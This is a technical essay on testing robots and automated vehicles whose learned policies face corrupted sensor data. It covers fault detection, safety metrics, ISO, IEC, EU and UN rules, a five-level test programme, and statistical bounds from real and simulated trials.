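Restoration software tries to clean the image before the policy receives it. In *LIBERO-MAX*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this on 300 simulated robot-arm tasks in which sensor noise began midway and continued to the end. A program rated the quality of each image and, when the rating was low, removed noise and filled in damaged areas. The researchers did not retrain the policy, a model called X-VLA.

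| Processing | Success without added noise | Success with added noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 40.7% |
| Restoration when needed | 67.0% | 47.7% |
| Restoration of every image | 68.3% | 47.3% |

Restoring only the images that failed a quality check turned 33 failures into successes and 12 successes into failures, recovering about a quarter of the loss. This had no clear advantage over restoring every image.

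The average understates how much the 12 new failures matter for safety, although Zhang and colleagues measured success, not collisions. Software that fills in a damaged area draws what is likely to be there. If the damage hides a child's legs and the area around them is floor, the software may draw more floor. A later quality check will probably accept the result because it looks clean.

### Fault detection and fallback

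Long before learned policies, engineers had a standard procedure for handling bad sensors, called fault detection, isolation and recovery. Several sensors measure the same quantity, and software compares their readings with one another or with a prediction. If the difference, called the residual, is large, it triggers an alarm. When two speed sensors disagree, the comparison reveals a fault but doesn't show which sensor has it. With three, the software can usually reject the one that disagrees with the other two, but this doesn't help in a common-cause failure, where something such as fog affects all the sensors at once.

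A stricter alarm threshold reduces false alarms but delays the response to real faults. Suppose a detector checks ten frames a second, wrongly flagging 1% of healthy frames and correctly flagging 90% of faulty ones, each independently. If a single flag triggers the alarm, there are about 360 false alarms an hour, and a real fault triggers the alarm after 0.11 seconds on average. If the alarm requires three flags in a row, there is about one false alarm every 28 hours, but the average delay rises to 0.37 seconds. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels another 39 centimetres during the added delay. In practice, false flags tend to cluster, for example while the sun is low, so the reduction in false alarms would be smaller.

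Some faults leave enough time for this. When Suh and colleagues froze an arm's wrist camera, the arm's movement commands stayed almost identical to normal ones for the first 20 steps (one second). Between 2.5 and 4 seconds, they had almost no relation to normal ones. A frame counter that stops advancing would reveal the fault well within the first second. Without detection, a freeze from the start was much more harmful than a blackout. With π0.5, the arm pressed on something with more than 100 newtons for at least five steps in a row in 36% of episodes with the frozen camera, and in none with the black one.

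An alarm about a failed sensor helps only if the agent responds suitably. A wheeled robot can use the stopping-distance calculation to decide how far to continue. It can drive slowly through the space it remembers as clear, then stop before that space runs out if the sensor hasn't recovered. The robot's reaction time includes the detection delay, so a robot with a slow detector has to drive more slowly even before a sensor fails.

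### Silent errors

An agent can begin these responses only if something reports the fault in time, and nothing did in the Tesla crashes in glare and fog. In the tests by Thomas and colleagues, ORB-SLAM2 returned no usable path under Gaussian noise, impulse noise or snow at any recorded severity. A robot can respond to such a loss by stopping, switching to another sensor or trying to find its position again. The learned trackers gave no such signal when their positions were wrong. A planner may therefore use the wrong positions as if they were correct, and steer the robot into a wall that it places elsewhere on the map.

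When an error goes undetected, the reaction time in the stopping-distance formula is as long as the error lasts. A program that loses tracking more often can therefore be safer than one that makes silent errors, provided that the robot has a fallback.

A program that often reports failure can still make silent errors. On one clean recording, ORB-SLAM2 returned a path with a typical error of 518 metres. Testers therefore need to count how often each program is wrong without reporting failure, in good conditions as well as bad.

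### Measuring safety under corruption

Unlike total cost and success rate, the measures below capture these differences, but each can make a bad agent look good if a tester reports it alone.

| Measure | Definition | How a bad agent can score well |
|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | Time from the start of the corruption to the alarm | The average leaves out faults it never detects |
| False-alarm rate | Alarms per hour on healthy data | It almost never raises an alarm |
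| Cost per step | Total cost divided by total steps, over all episodes | It stands still and accumulates steps without cost |
| Safe-stop rate | Share of episodes requiring a stop in which the robot stops without a violation | It also stops when it could safely continue |

Measuring cost per step avoids rewarding an agent for crashing early. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, a simulated drone flew in a circle for up to 300 steps while an attacker corrupted its observations. When the perturbation budget rose from 0.05 to 0.10, the average cost per episode fell from 54.8 to 43.2. With a cost limit of 50, the drone would have failed the milder test and passed the harsher one. But across the full range of budgets, from 0.01 to 0.20, cost per step rose from 0.092 to 0.264, and the share of episodes that ended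 early rose from 4% to 94%.

A crash may not add to the cost. In the same study's driving simulator, only speeding added to the cost, while collisions and leaving the road ended the episode. Testers should therefore report the share of episodes that end in a crash alongside the cost per step.

For the real wheeled robot, the study used a stricter rule that counted every step remaining after the robot left the track as a violation. If a robot leaves at step 93 of 300 with no earlier violations, 69% of its steps count as violations. This rule keeps an early exit from looking safe, but in a test with a fallback it should apply only to crashes. Otherwise, a robot that detects a blackout and stops in time gets the same score as one that drives off the track.

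To measure the safe-stop rate, a tester has to know in advance which episodes require a stop. The stopping-distance calculation can identify them in simple cases. For example, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second with 5 metres of clear floor and no moving obstacles should drive through a one-second blackout and stop in a ten-second one. In a test with 50 episodes of each kind, a robot that always stops has a safe-stop rate of 100% but makes 50 needless stops, while a robot that never stops drives through all the short blackouts but has a safe-stop rate of zero.

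## What do safety standards and regulators ask about sensor faults?

Safety rules usually accept a controlled stop as a proper response to lost sensing, but they differ in which losses a manufacturer must consider and what evidence it must provide. Most distinguish a broken sensor from a working one that can't sense reliably in its surroundings.

### A broken camera and a blinded one

For machinery, including warehouse robots, ISO 13849 covers malfunctions in the safety-related controls. For road vehicles, ISO 26262 applies to a broken camera and ISO 21448 to a working one blinded by low sun. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), excludes faults that ISO 26262 covers. ISO marked the 2022 edition for revision in October 2025.

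European law makes the same division. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the conditions for approving driverless vehicles for predefined areas, fixed routes and automated valet parking. Its definition of operational safety includes fog, rain and sunlight as hazards "without system faults". The regulation also gives low sun glaring into cameras as an example of a critical scenario.

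| | Camera electronics fail | Low sun blinds a working camera |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for road vehicles | ISO 26262 | ISO 21448 |
| Term in the EU regulation | Functional safety | Operational safety |
| Type of test scenario | Failure scenario | Critical scenario |
| Typical evidence | Failure rates and self-tests | Hours of low sun, and detection performance in it |

Some events belong in both columns. For example, the sun may blind a camera only because its lens coating has worn away. The EU regulation requires manufacturers to manage wear over the vehicle's lifetime, especially in sensors. The Tesla crashes in glare and fog appear to belong in the right-hand column, since the cameras were apparently working.

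### Performance level and diagnostic coverage

ISO 13849 rates a safety function, such as stopping for a person, partly by how often its hardware fails in a dangerous way, meaning one that would prevent the stop. The ratings, called performance levels, run from a (the weakest) to e. Level c allows between 1 and 3 dangerous failures per million hours, and level d allows between 0.1 and 1.

Diagnostic coverage, DC, is the share of dangerous failures that the machine's self-tests detect. If λ is the rate of all dangerous failures and the machine stops safely whenever a self-test finds one, the remaining rate is:

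λ_undetected = (1 − DC) · λ

A sensor without self-tests that fails dangerously once in 100 years of continuous use (876,000 hours) has a rate of 1.14 dangerous failures per million hours, which is in the range for level c. Adding self-tests that catch 90% of these failures lowers the rate to 0.114 per million hours, in the range for level d. The standard's own method is more cautious because the test circuit can also fail. It also accounts for how the hardware is arranged, so a single channel with self-tests can reach level d but not e, however good the tests are.

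Suppose the robot also faces low sun for 20 hours a year, and the sensor can't detect people during those hours. The calculated rate of undetected failures stays at about one in a thousand years because nothing has failed. ISO 13849 does require the safety function to work in the expected environment, but the formula has no term for that, so a buyer can't use "level d" to judge how well a sensor copes with glare.

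### Person detection on mobile robots

The main standard for warehouse robots is ISO 3691-4, *Industrial trucks — Safety requirements and verification — Part 4* (2023), which applies to driverless industrial trucks, including autonomous mobile robots. *Updated edition of ISO 3691-4 published* (2023), by the automation company Pilz, explains that the standard sets performance levels for functions such as person detection and braking. Person detection generally requires level d. The detection tests use cylinders in place of people, with a thin upright one for a lower leg and a thicker one lying on the floor for a body.

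ANSI's *ISO 3691-4:2023 Driverless Industrial Trucks* notes that the brakes have to stop the truck within the range of its person detection. Suppose a truck detects people up to 3 metres away and needs all 3 metres to stop from 2 metres per second. If a wet floor reduces its braking from 1 to 0.6 metres per second squared, it needs 4.3 metres and no longer meets the requirement, even though its sensor works as well as before.

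The final draft of ISO 3691-4 refers to the 2015 edition of ISO 13849-1, and a dated reference covers only the edition it names. ISO published a new edition of ISO 13849-1 in 2023, so a manufacturer has to check which edition its safety calculation follows.

ISO 3691-4 does not cover the additional hazards of severe conditions (such as extreme climates and freezers), public roads or public zones. For public zones, ISO points to the 2014 edition of ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots, such as machines that fetch objects in a home or carry a person. It requires protective stops, with lower performance levels for small, slow robots than for large ones. It also treats a wrong autonomous decision as a separate hazard, which is closer than a list of component failures to the problem of a learned policy.

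A delivery robot on a pavement doesn't fit clearly under either the machinery rules or the vehicle rules. UN expert groups had concluded by June 2026 that delivery robots might eventually need their own vehicle category, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

### Tests for safety laser scanners

Most warehouse robots detect people with a safety laser scanner, a lidar that usually sweeps a single horizontal plane. An engineer configures the scanner with a protective field, an area that must stay clear. When something enters the field, the scanner switches off its output signals and the robot brakes. A cut cable also interrupts the signals, so the robot stops then too.

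IEC 61496-3 is the product standard for these scanners and comes closer to a corruption test than anything else in this field. Testers check that the scanner detects a very dark object that reflects only about 2% of the light. They also dirty its front window and aim lamps and a second scanner of the same design at it. The scanner must keep working normally under moderate interference, but may stop the robot if the interference is stronger. It must not fail to danger, which means leaving the robot free to drive when somebody is in the scanner's field.

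Robustness benchmarks for learned policies rarely have this second criterion, and it would suit them well.

IEC TS 62998-1, a 2019 technical specification, extends the approach to safety sensors that have no product standard, to combinations of sensors and to outdoor use. The manufacturer has to state the conditions in which the sensor reliably detects people, and show that it does so. The manufacturer can then give limits for rain and fog in physical units, rather than the levels 1 to 5 used in image benchmarks.

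### When a separate safety sensor is enough

If a certified scanner can stop the robot whatever the policy does, the policy's robustness matters less. Let d be the rate at which the policy drives the robot at a person and m the chance that the scanner fails to stop it in time. If the two are independent, the collision rate is d · m.

Suppose the policy drives at somebody once in 10,000 hours with clean observations, and the scanner fails to stop the robot once in 100,000 such cases. That gives one collision per billion hours. If corrupted camera images make the policy 100 times worse, the rate is still only one collision per ten million hours. For a slow robot on a flat warehouse floor, this is a strong argument for relying on the scanner, and money is probably better spent on keeping it clean than on adversarial training.

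The multiplication no longer works in a common-cause failure. If whatever corrupts the camera also makes the scanner miss one person in 100, the rate rises to one collision per 10,000 hours. A knock to a bumper that carries both sensors could do this by tilting the scanner. If the scanner is mounted 15 centimetres above the floor, an upward tilt of 3 degrees raises its beam to 31 centimetres at a distance of three metres, high enough to pass over a person lying down.

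A scanner with one horizontal plane also can't detect a table edge above that plane or a staircase leading down. Robots often shrink or switch off part of the protective field to dock at a shelf, and then the policy or the route planner has to keep the robot away from people. The scanner doesn't protect anyone from an arm mounted on top of the robot if the arm reaches outside the field.

Speed is a harder limit, because a car braking at 4 metres per second squared from 50 kilometres per hour travels 24 metres after the brakes engage, far beyond a protective field of a few metres. The scanner can also only trigger a stop, which is the wrong response for a two-legged robot in mid-stride or a vehicle on a level crossing. In these cases safety again depends on the main perception system and the learned policy, and on how they behave under corruption.

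### Rules for driverless vehicles

Road-vehicle rules apply to the driving system as a whole. The 2022 text of the European Commission's regulation, since amended, requires the system to recognise the limits of its operating domain, including rain, snow, fog and light intensity. When the system reaches a limit, or a failure prevents it from driving, it must carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, the regulation's term for a safe fallback that ends in a stop. It may set off again only after a self-check or an operator confirms that the cause has gone.

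Braking in this manoeuvre should normally not exceed 4 metres per second squared. At that rate, a vehicle travelling at 50 kilometres per hour takes about three and a half seconds and 24 metres to stop. If the sun has blinded the front camera, the vehicle has to cover that distance using other sensors or stored information about the road.

A car with a driver on board has more time to respond to a sensor fault, but it usually has to keep driving while it waits for the driver to take over. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, entered into force on 22 January 2021 (United Nations, 2020). Under UNECE's text of the regulation, the system must immediately demand that the driver take over if a failure affects its ability to meet the requirements. If the driver doesn't respond, the car starts a stopping manoeuvre, but no sooner than ten seconds after the demand. At 100 kilometres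 per hour, it covers about 280 metres in that time. The car can start the manoeuvre earlier after a "severe" failure, and the manufacturer declares which failures are severe. If the manufacturer doesn't include the loss of a front sensor, the car's other sensors need to be good enough for ten more seconds of driving.

New UN rules for fully automated driving leave even more of the details to manufacturers. The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted them in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They consist of draft UN Regulation 185, for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and a parallel global technical regulation. The United Nations (2026) notice for Regulation 185 is dated 30 July and gives countries six months to object, so the regulation was not yet in force in early December. It will fail if more than a fifth of the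 countries in the agreement object. Countries that have signed up to the global technical regulation, including the United States, still have to decide how much of it to put into national law, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). China has its own mandatory standard, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as applying to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027.

The UN drafts rely more on safety management, a safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as a "structured, evidence-based argument" that the vehicle is safe enough for the market.

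UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products whose third edition came out in 2023, uses the same approach. For a camera blinded by the sun, the main claim might be that glare doesn't create an unreasonable risk. Supporting claims could be that the software detects the glare within 0.3 seconds and that the lidar covers the road until the vehicle has stopped. The manufacturer has to give evidence for each claim and say what would prove it wrong. A test with whitened camera frames could support the claim about detecting glare if the frames resemble real glare, but it wouldn't support the claim about the lidar.

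The amount of evidence needed is also debatable. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed guidance for the UN rules on how many tests of a fallback are sufficient. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the text encourages manufacturers to justify their number of scenarios, but the proposal removed references to statistical methods for choosing a sample size. This is a loss because, after 50 fallback tests without a failure, a manufacturer can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 6% of such fallbacks fail, and an approval authority should know that. A June proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) is more helpful because it would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain.

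### European law on machinery and AI

The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. The annex that links ISO 3691-4 to European law still refers to the directive. Under the regulation, control systems must withstand the stresses of operation and outside influences, whether intended or not. An autonomous mobile machine must work in a protected zone or have devices that detect people, animals and obstacles where these could be at risk.

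The regulation also requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. It is debatable whether this includes a policy that stops learning before the robot is sold. Manufacturers can largely avoid the question by using a conventional scanner for the safety function, so the law gives them another reason to keep the learned policy out of that function.

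Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. They must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, and the article lists backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. As passed in 2024, the act applied these duties from 2 August 2027 to AI safety components of machines that need an outside assessment. Road vehicles have their own approval rules, so Article 15 does not apply to them directly.

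In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing that timetable through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that would delay the duties for AI in products to August 2028 at the latest. The law has entered into force, according to a headline listed in ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A robot manufacturer should therefore check its duties and their dates against the amended act, not the 2024 version.

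### Does any rule fix a corruption level?

None of these standards and laws sets a noise level σ, a perturbation budget ε or a severity level that a learned policy has to withstand. IEC 61496-3 sets test conditions, but for a scanner with a single narrow purpose. The EU regulation for driverless vehicles mentions fog but doesn't give a visibility in metres. The manufacturer sets the limits of the operating domain and the criteria for acceptable risk, with a manually driven vehicle in similar service as the comparison.

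There are good reasons not to set a fixed level. A fixed σ would mean different things for different cameras, and manufacturers would train their policies to pass that one test. A shuttle that never leaves a covered car park doesn't need to be tested in snow. But without any fixed level, buyers can't easily compare two approved vehicles. One manufacturer might declare a fog limit of 200 metres and another 50 metres, and each could be approved using a different simulator and a different number of tests.

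The vehicle with the 200-metre limit can be just as safe if it detects when visibility falls below 200 metres and stops in time. Under such rules, safety depends heavily on how well the vehicle detects that it has left its operating domain. The software in the Tesla crashes failed at a very similar task. An approval authority therefore needs to know how often the vehicle fails to detect that it has crossed a limit, and how late it reacts.

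## Which test levels support a claim of robustness for a deployed robot?

Standards and laws don't set a level of sensor corruption that learned policies must withstand, so a manufacturer has to choose its own tests and explain what a pass means. The five-level programme below combines evidence on real faults, simulation and safe fallbacks, but no standard or study prescribes it in this form. The pass marks differ between levels because a robot should keep driving through ordinary noise but stop when it loses all its sensors.

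### A programme in five levels

| Level | Source of the parameters | Duration and timing | Pass mark | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured noise | Recordings from the robot's own sensors | The whole run, with errors that persist as they do in the recordings | Continue the task within the cost limit | The robot is safe with healthy sensors in clear conditions |
| Expected degradation | A survey of the operating domain | As long as the robot stays in the affected place or weather | Continue or slow down, and stop beyond the declared limit | The robot is safe in the declared conditions up to that limit |
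| Single sensor fault | Repair logs and lists of fault types | From one frame to permanent, starting during each kind of manoeuvre | Continue if the other sensors suffice, otherwise slow down or stop | The robot handles the listed faults one at a time |
| Common-cause loss | Wiring diagrams, shared parts and the site survey | All affected sensors at once, until the robot has stopped | Stop safely | The robot reaches a safe state from the tested speeds and places |
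| Worst-case search | Limits taken from the other four levels | Chosen by the search | None, because the aim is to find weaknesses | No failure rate, only a list of weaknesses to fix |

For measured noise, the recordings should come from a moving robot, since neither bench recordings nor simulated white noise contain all of its errors.

It is best to set levels of expected degradation in physical units and search for the level at which the robot stops being safe. Hefny and colleagues note that this level can also indicate when a robot should slow down or stop. The declared limit needs a margin because the robot may misjudge how bad the conditions are.

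The effect of a single fault depends on when it starts. *FaultGene* (2026), which presents a tool for generating fault tests for driving software, found that following another vehicle was fairly robust to sensor faults, while overtaking was the most sensitive of three manoeuvres. A test that always froze the camera on a straight road would miss this difference. The effect also depends on how long the fault lasts and how strong it is. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) automatically searched the settings of camera and lidar faults and found safety violations in the driving system Apollo. Physical experiments supported the findings.

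To find common-cause losses, testers can list every part two sensors share, such as a power converter, a computer or a bumper, and disable each in turn. In the worst-case search, disturbances may combine and start at any moment, but each must stay within measured limits, as in the walking-robot tests by Shi and colleagues.

Pass criteria also need to be numerical. *ROBOGATE* (2026), a testing system for robots that pick up objects, passes a policy only if it meets five separate thresholds, including a grasp success rate of at least 92% and no collisions. Separate thresholds are safer than a single weighted score, which would let extra successes make up for a collision. But "no collisions" is a far stricter requirement in 5,000 episodes than in 50. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule that accounts for the number of trials. A policy advances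 only if the lower confidence bound on its success rate is above the required level and the upper confidence bound on its rate of safety violations is within the permitted risk.

### The programme applied to an indoor delivery robot

Suppose a robot delivers medicines in a hospital at up to 1 metre per second. It has a lidar that scans one horizontal plane, a forward-facing depth camera, and wheel odometry. It needs 1 metre to stop from full speed. These values are illustrative, but some of the other values come from published recordings.

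*Bootstrap Perception Under Hardware Depth Failure for Indoor Robot Navigation* reports that, on average, 45% of a depth camera's pixels were invalid during a 410-second drive in a university corridor. In a separate stretch of 459 frames (about 15 seconds) with polished floors and glass doors, the average was 78%. The paper counts readings beyond 5 metres as invalid, so some of these pixels may simply have pointed down a long corridor.

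People can also be hard to detect. In the experiments for *Using 3-D LiDAR Data for Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), dark clothing left holes in the lidar data even when the wearer was close to the robot. One person wore a reflective vest over black cotton, and the lidar returned points only from the vest. The delivery robot's lidar might scan at shin height, where it would mostly hit trousers.

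| Level | Test | Origin of the values | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured noise | Lidar distances are off by 2 cm, with errors that persist between scans, and one wheel slips by 1% | Illustrative | Reaches the goal without contact |
| Expected degradation | 45% of depth pixels are missing throughout, and 78% for 15 seconds | Sourced from the corridor recordings | Continues, but slows down where depth data are sparse |
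| Expected degradation | A person in dark trousers returns only one lidar pulse in five | Effect sourced, share illustrative | Stops before contact |
| Single sensor fault | The depth camera freezes for half a second or for ten seconds, with 3 metres clear ahead | Illustrative | Drives through the short freeze and stops in the long one |
| Common-cause loss | The lidar and depth camera both go silent at full speed | Illustrative | Stops within 1 metre |
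| Common-cause loss | A closed glass door blocks the route | Effect sourced | Stops before the glass |
| Worst-case search | A program combines and times all of these disturbances | Limits from the rows above | None, but testers report every collision |

Real gaps in a depth image can cover a whole pane of glass or a stretch of floor. A test that matches only the percentage of missing pixels and deletes pixels at random would be too easy, because valid pixels would surround nearly every gap. It is better to replay recorded gaps, or to drive the robot down the corridor itself.

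The robot has to stop during the long camera freeze even though its lidar still works, because the lidar scans only one plane. In the corridor study, adding depth data to the lidar data increased the number of obstacle cells on the robot's map by 55%, although some of the added obstacles were false.

Glass is the hardest case for this robot. *GlassGuard* (2026) explains that lidar pulses may pass through glass, so a glass door can be missing from the robot's map. The depth camera can also lose its readings on the door. Both sensors can therefore miss a closed glass door even though neither has failed, and the robot may meet one on every trip. If it stopped whenever depth data were missing, it would hardly move in a corridor like the recorded one.

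Marking the glass on the map beforehand would help. GlassGuard's software does this by combining camera and lidar data, and its panoramic version covered 85% of the glass in tests across nine building-scale scenes. Testers would still have to check the remaining 15% and look for open passages that the software wrongly marks as blocked. An ultrasonic sensor, which detects glass by its echo, would also help this robot.

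### Why exposure matters

A corruption test measures the chance of harm once a disturbance has begun. The risk in operation also depends on how often the disturbance occurs. If disturbances of different types occur separately, then:

harms per hour = Σᵢ λᵢ hᵢ

Here λᵢ is the number of episodes of type i per hour of operation, and hᵢ is the chance that one episode causes harm. The rates in this example are invented.

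| | Frozen camera | Glare |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Once in 2,000 hours | 20 times in 1,000 hours |
| Chance of harm per episode | 10% | 0.5% |
| Harms per hour | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ |

One freeze is 20 times as likely to cause harm as one episode of glare, but glare is 40 times as common and so causes twice as many harms. In a fleet of 50 robots that each work 4,000 hours a year, freezes would cause about 10 harms a year and glare about 20. Halving the chance of harm from glare would prevent as many harms as eliminating freezes.

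The same sum can be calculated over scenarios instead of hours. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) divides a vehicle's operating domain into kinds of scenario and weights the failure probability of each by its share of real operation. A description of an operating domain normally lists the permitted conditions without their frequencies, so it doesn't provide these weights.

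*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes adding the frequencies, so that a test result describes the environment in which the system will work. For example, if a train's software detects people on the track with 99.9999% sensitivity, it should miss at most one person in a million in that environment.

The sum treats all harms as equal, so a bump against a wall counts as much as a fall down a staircase. Yang and colleagues multiply the probability of each hazard by the loss it would cause. The sum can also be wrong if disturbances tend to coincide. A tester could treat glare on a dirty lens as a separate type of disturbance, with its own frequency and trials.

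The frequencies may be very uncertain. The inspection robot described by Staniaszek and colleagues needed two camera-driver restarts in 49 days, or one per 588 hours of deployment and one per 6.5 hours of active missions. If restarts occur independently, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about an eighth of the observed rate to 3.6 times that rate. A manufacturer could run thousands of trials with a frozen camera and still not know the resulting risk to within a factor of ten.

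### What a series of passed trials proves

Suppose a robot has a probability p of failing each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it passes all n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a paper on early trials of medical treatments, uses this expression to find the highest p that is still plausible after a series without a bad event. For 95% confidence:

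(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a robot completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is roughly 3/n, where the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, gives the bound as 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8% after 50. After 300 such trials, it is about 1%.

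In the invented example, testers would need 29 trials without harm to show that a freeze causes harm at most 10% of the time, and 598 to show that glare does so at most 0.5% of the time. Glare is milder but needs about 20 times as many trials because it is so common that even a small chance of harm matters. If the robot passed every trial and the frequencies were correct, the two disturbances together would cause at most 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ harms per hour. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so confidence in the total is at least 90%.

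One harmful episode in the 598 glare trials would raise that bound from 0.5% to about 0.8%. If the developers then fixed the software, the 597 passes would be evidence about the old version, so repeating only the failed trial would not restore the 0.5% bound.

Real trials are rarely independent, since those on one day may share the same light, temperature and calibration. Yang and colleagues use a standard correction for this. If testers run m trials in each session, and outcomes within a session have a correlation of ρ, then n trials are worth about:

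n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 300 trials in 15 sessions of 20 and a within-session correlation of 0.1, the effective number of trials is 103, and the bound rises from 1% to 2.9%. If the outcomes within each session were always identical, the effective number would be 15 and the bound would be 18%.

Trials also have to cover the range of robots and conditions in the claim. According to *Physical AI*, repeated trials capture variation in how a robot carries out a task, while different scenes, robots, sites and operators add more. Three hundred trials with one robot in one corridor therefore can't support a claim about a fleet.

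### Why simulated trials bound only simulated risk

If a robot completes 10,000 simulated trials without a failure, its failure probability in the simulator is below about 0.03%. Zhao and colleagues divide the difference between a simulated and a real risk estimate into three parts: the sampling error of the simulated trials, the sampling error of the real ones, and the simulator's bias. More trials reduce the sampling errors but not the bias. If the simulated glass reflects every lidar pulse, for example, the robot can pass a million trials without encountering a door that its lidar can't detect.

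In an illustrative example from Zhao and colleagues, a vehicle has 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). They accept the simulator only if they have 95% confidence that the two estimates differ by less than two percentage points. The confidence is 83% at first and rises only to 91% when they double the number of simulated scenarios, so they then improve the simulator. Even a simulator that passes this check may match only the limited real sample used to test it.

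Simulation can still help testers learn more from each real trial. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, describe a method based on imaginary bets. For each candidate failure rate μ, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against μ before every real trial, using the predictions of many simulators to choose the stake λ. After the trial, the gambler's money M becomes:

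M_new = M_old · [1 + λ(y − μ)]

where y is 1 if the robot failed and 0 if it passed. If μ is the true failure rate, the chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. Testers can therefore reject every candidate rate against which the gambler has reached 20, and the remaining rates form the confidence interval.

A poor simulator leads to poor bets and a wide interval, but the interval remains valid because only real outcomes change the gambler's money. Testers may also stop whenever they like, whereas the usual methods lose their guarantee if testers stop when the results look good. In Chen and Weng's experiments, the intervals were about 52% narrower on average than with other methods, and about 32% narrower with 30 or fewer real trials.

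When a robot passes every trial, even a perfect simulator can't lower the 3/n bound. Each pass multiplies the gambler's money by at most 1/(1 − μ), so the gambler can't reach 20 units until (1 − μ)ⁿ falls to 0.05, which is the condition that gives the 3/n rule.

### RoboVAST's 100,000 simulated runs

Simulation is useful for running large numbers of tests. *ROBOVAST* (Pasch, Wiest and colleagues, 2026) presents software that generates navigation tests and runs them in parallel. It also reports one of the largest published test campaigns for a mobile robot, which tested a simulated TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot, with standard navigation software on five indoor maps. The campaign ran each of 5,480 test variants 20 times, for a total of more than 100,000 runs and 1,873 kilometres of simulated travel.

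In 1,792 of the variants, the researchers degraded the lidar data. They tested every combination of dropout probability and standard deviation of the added noise, with each set to 0, 0.05, 0.10 or 0.15. The robot failed if the error in its estimated position, summed over the run, exceeded 0.3 metres, roughly its own diameter. It passed 26,041 runs and failed 5,409, a success rate of 82.80%.

The 20 repetitions let Pasch and colleagues separate systematic failures from random ones. Variants in which the robot failed every run accounted for 32.80% of the failures, and the rest came from variants it sometimes passed. In separate safety tests, which placed obstacles in or near the robot's path, the success rate was only 61.24%, and 94.02% of the failures came from variants it never passed.

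Developers can reproduce a systematic failure and look for its cause, or keep the robot away from the place where it happens. A random failure is easier to miss. If the robot fails a variant 20% of the time, a single run will miss the problem 80% of the time, but 20 runs will almost certainly include a failure. The split between systematic and random failures is rough, because a robot that fails a variant 90% of the time has only a 12% chance of failing all 20 runs. Some of the "random" failures therefore probably came from variants that the robot nearly always failed.

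The 82.80% is the share of runs with an acceptable position error, not how often the robot avoided hitting something. It also weights every noise setting equally, although some conditions would occur far more often than others in a real building. The safety tests don't provide a collision rate either, because their minimum distance was so conservative that the robot could pass the flat side of a box with 20 centimetres to spare and still fail.

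Excluded runs also affect the success rate. Twenty runs of each of 1,792 variants make 35,840, but the result covers only 31,450, apparently because Pasch and colleagues left out runs that failed at startup. This is reasonable for judging navigation software, but if all the missing runs counted as failures, the success rate would be 73%.

The campaign is most useful for planning other tests. Failures clustered at corners and doorways and near walls, and were rare in open areas and straight corridors. For the delivery robot, testers should start sensor faults in doorways and at corners as well as in the middle of a corridor. RoboVAST can't show whether a real TurtleBot would fail in the same places, and leaves that comparison to future work.

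### Do extreme tests waste effort?

Some tests are too extreme to support a claim of robustness for a deployed robot. Shi and colleagues give the example of applying 10,000 newtons of force to a 50-kilogram robot, which would reveal nothing useful about normal operation. How often a failure occurs also matters. Zhao and colleagues cite an older study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the bugs each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing many such bugs may improve safety less than fixing one that causes a failure every five years.

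But a search with well-chosen limits can find serious weaknesses that random tests miss. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck in simulation. Another vehicle cut in front of the truck, and the test added errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The error along the road had a standard deviation of 1 metre plus 2% of the distance. Warner and colleagues chose these values as an upper limit that the truck's sensors should stay within, so they did not have to measure real sensor noise.

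The truck never crashed in 2,000 runs with random errors. A program that had learned to cause collisions succeeded in 94.6% of 300 runs. A second program, which looked for more varied and more probable failures, caused nine collisions in 300 runs. The truck could still have avoided five of those nine by braking, so the planner was at fault in those five.

The 94.6% measures how well the search works, not how often the truck would crash. The random runs put the probability of a collision below about 0.15% per cut-in under the assumed errors.

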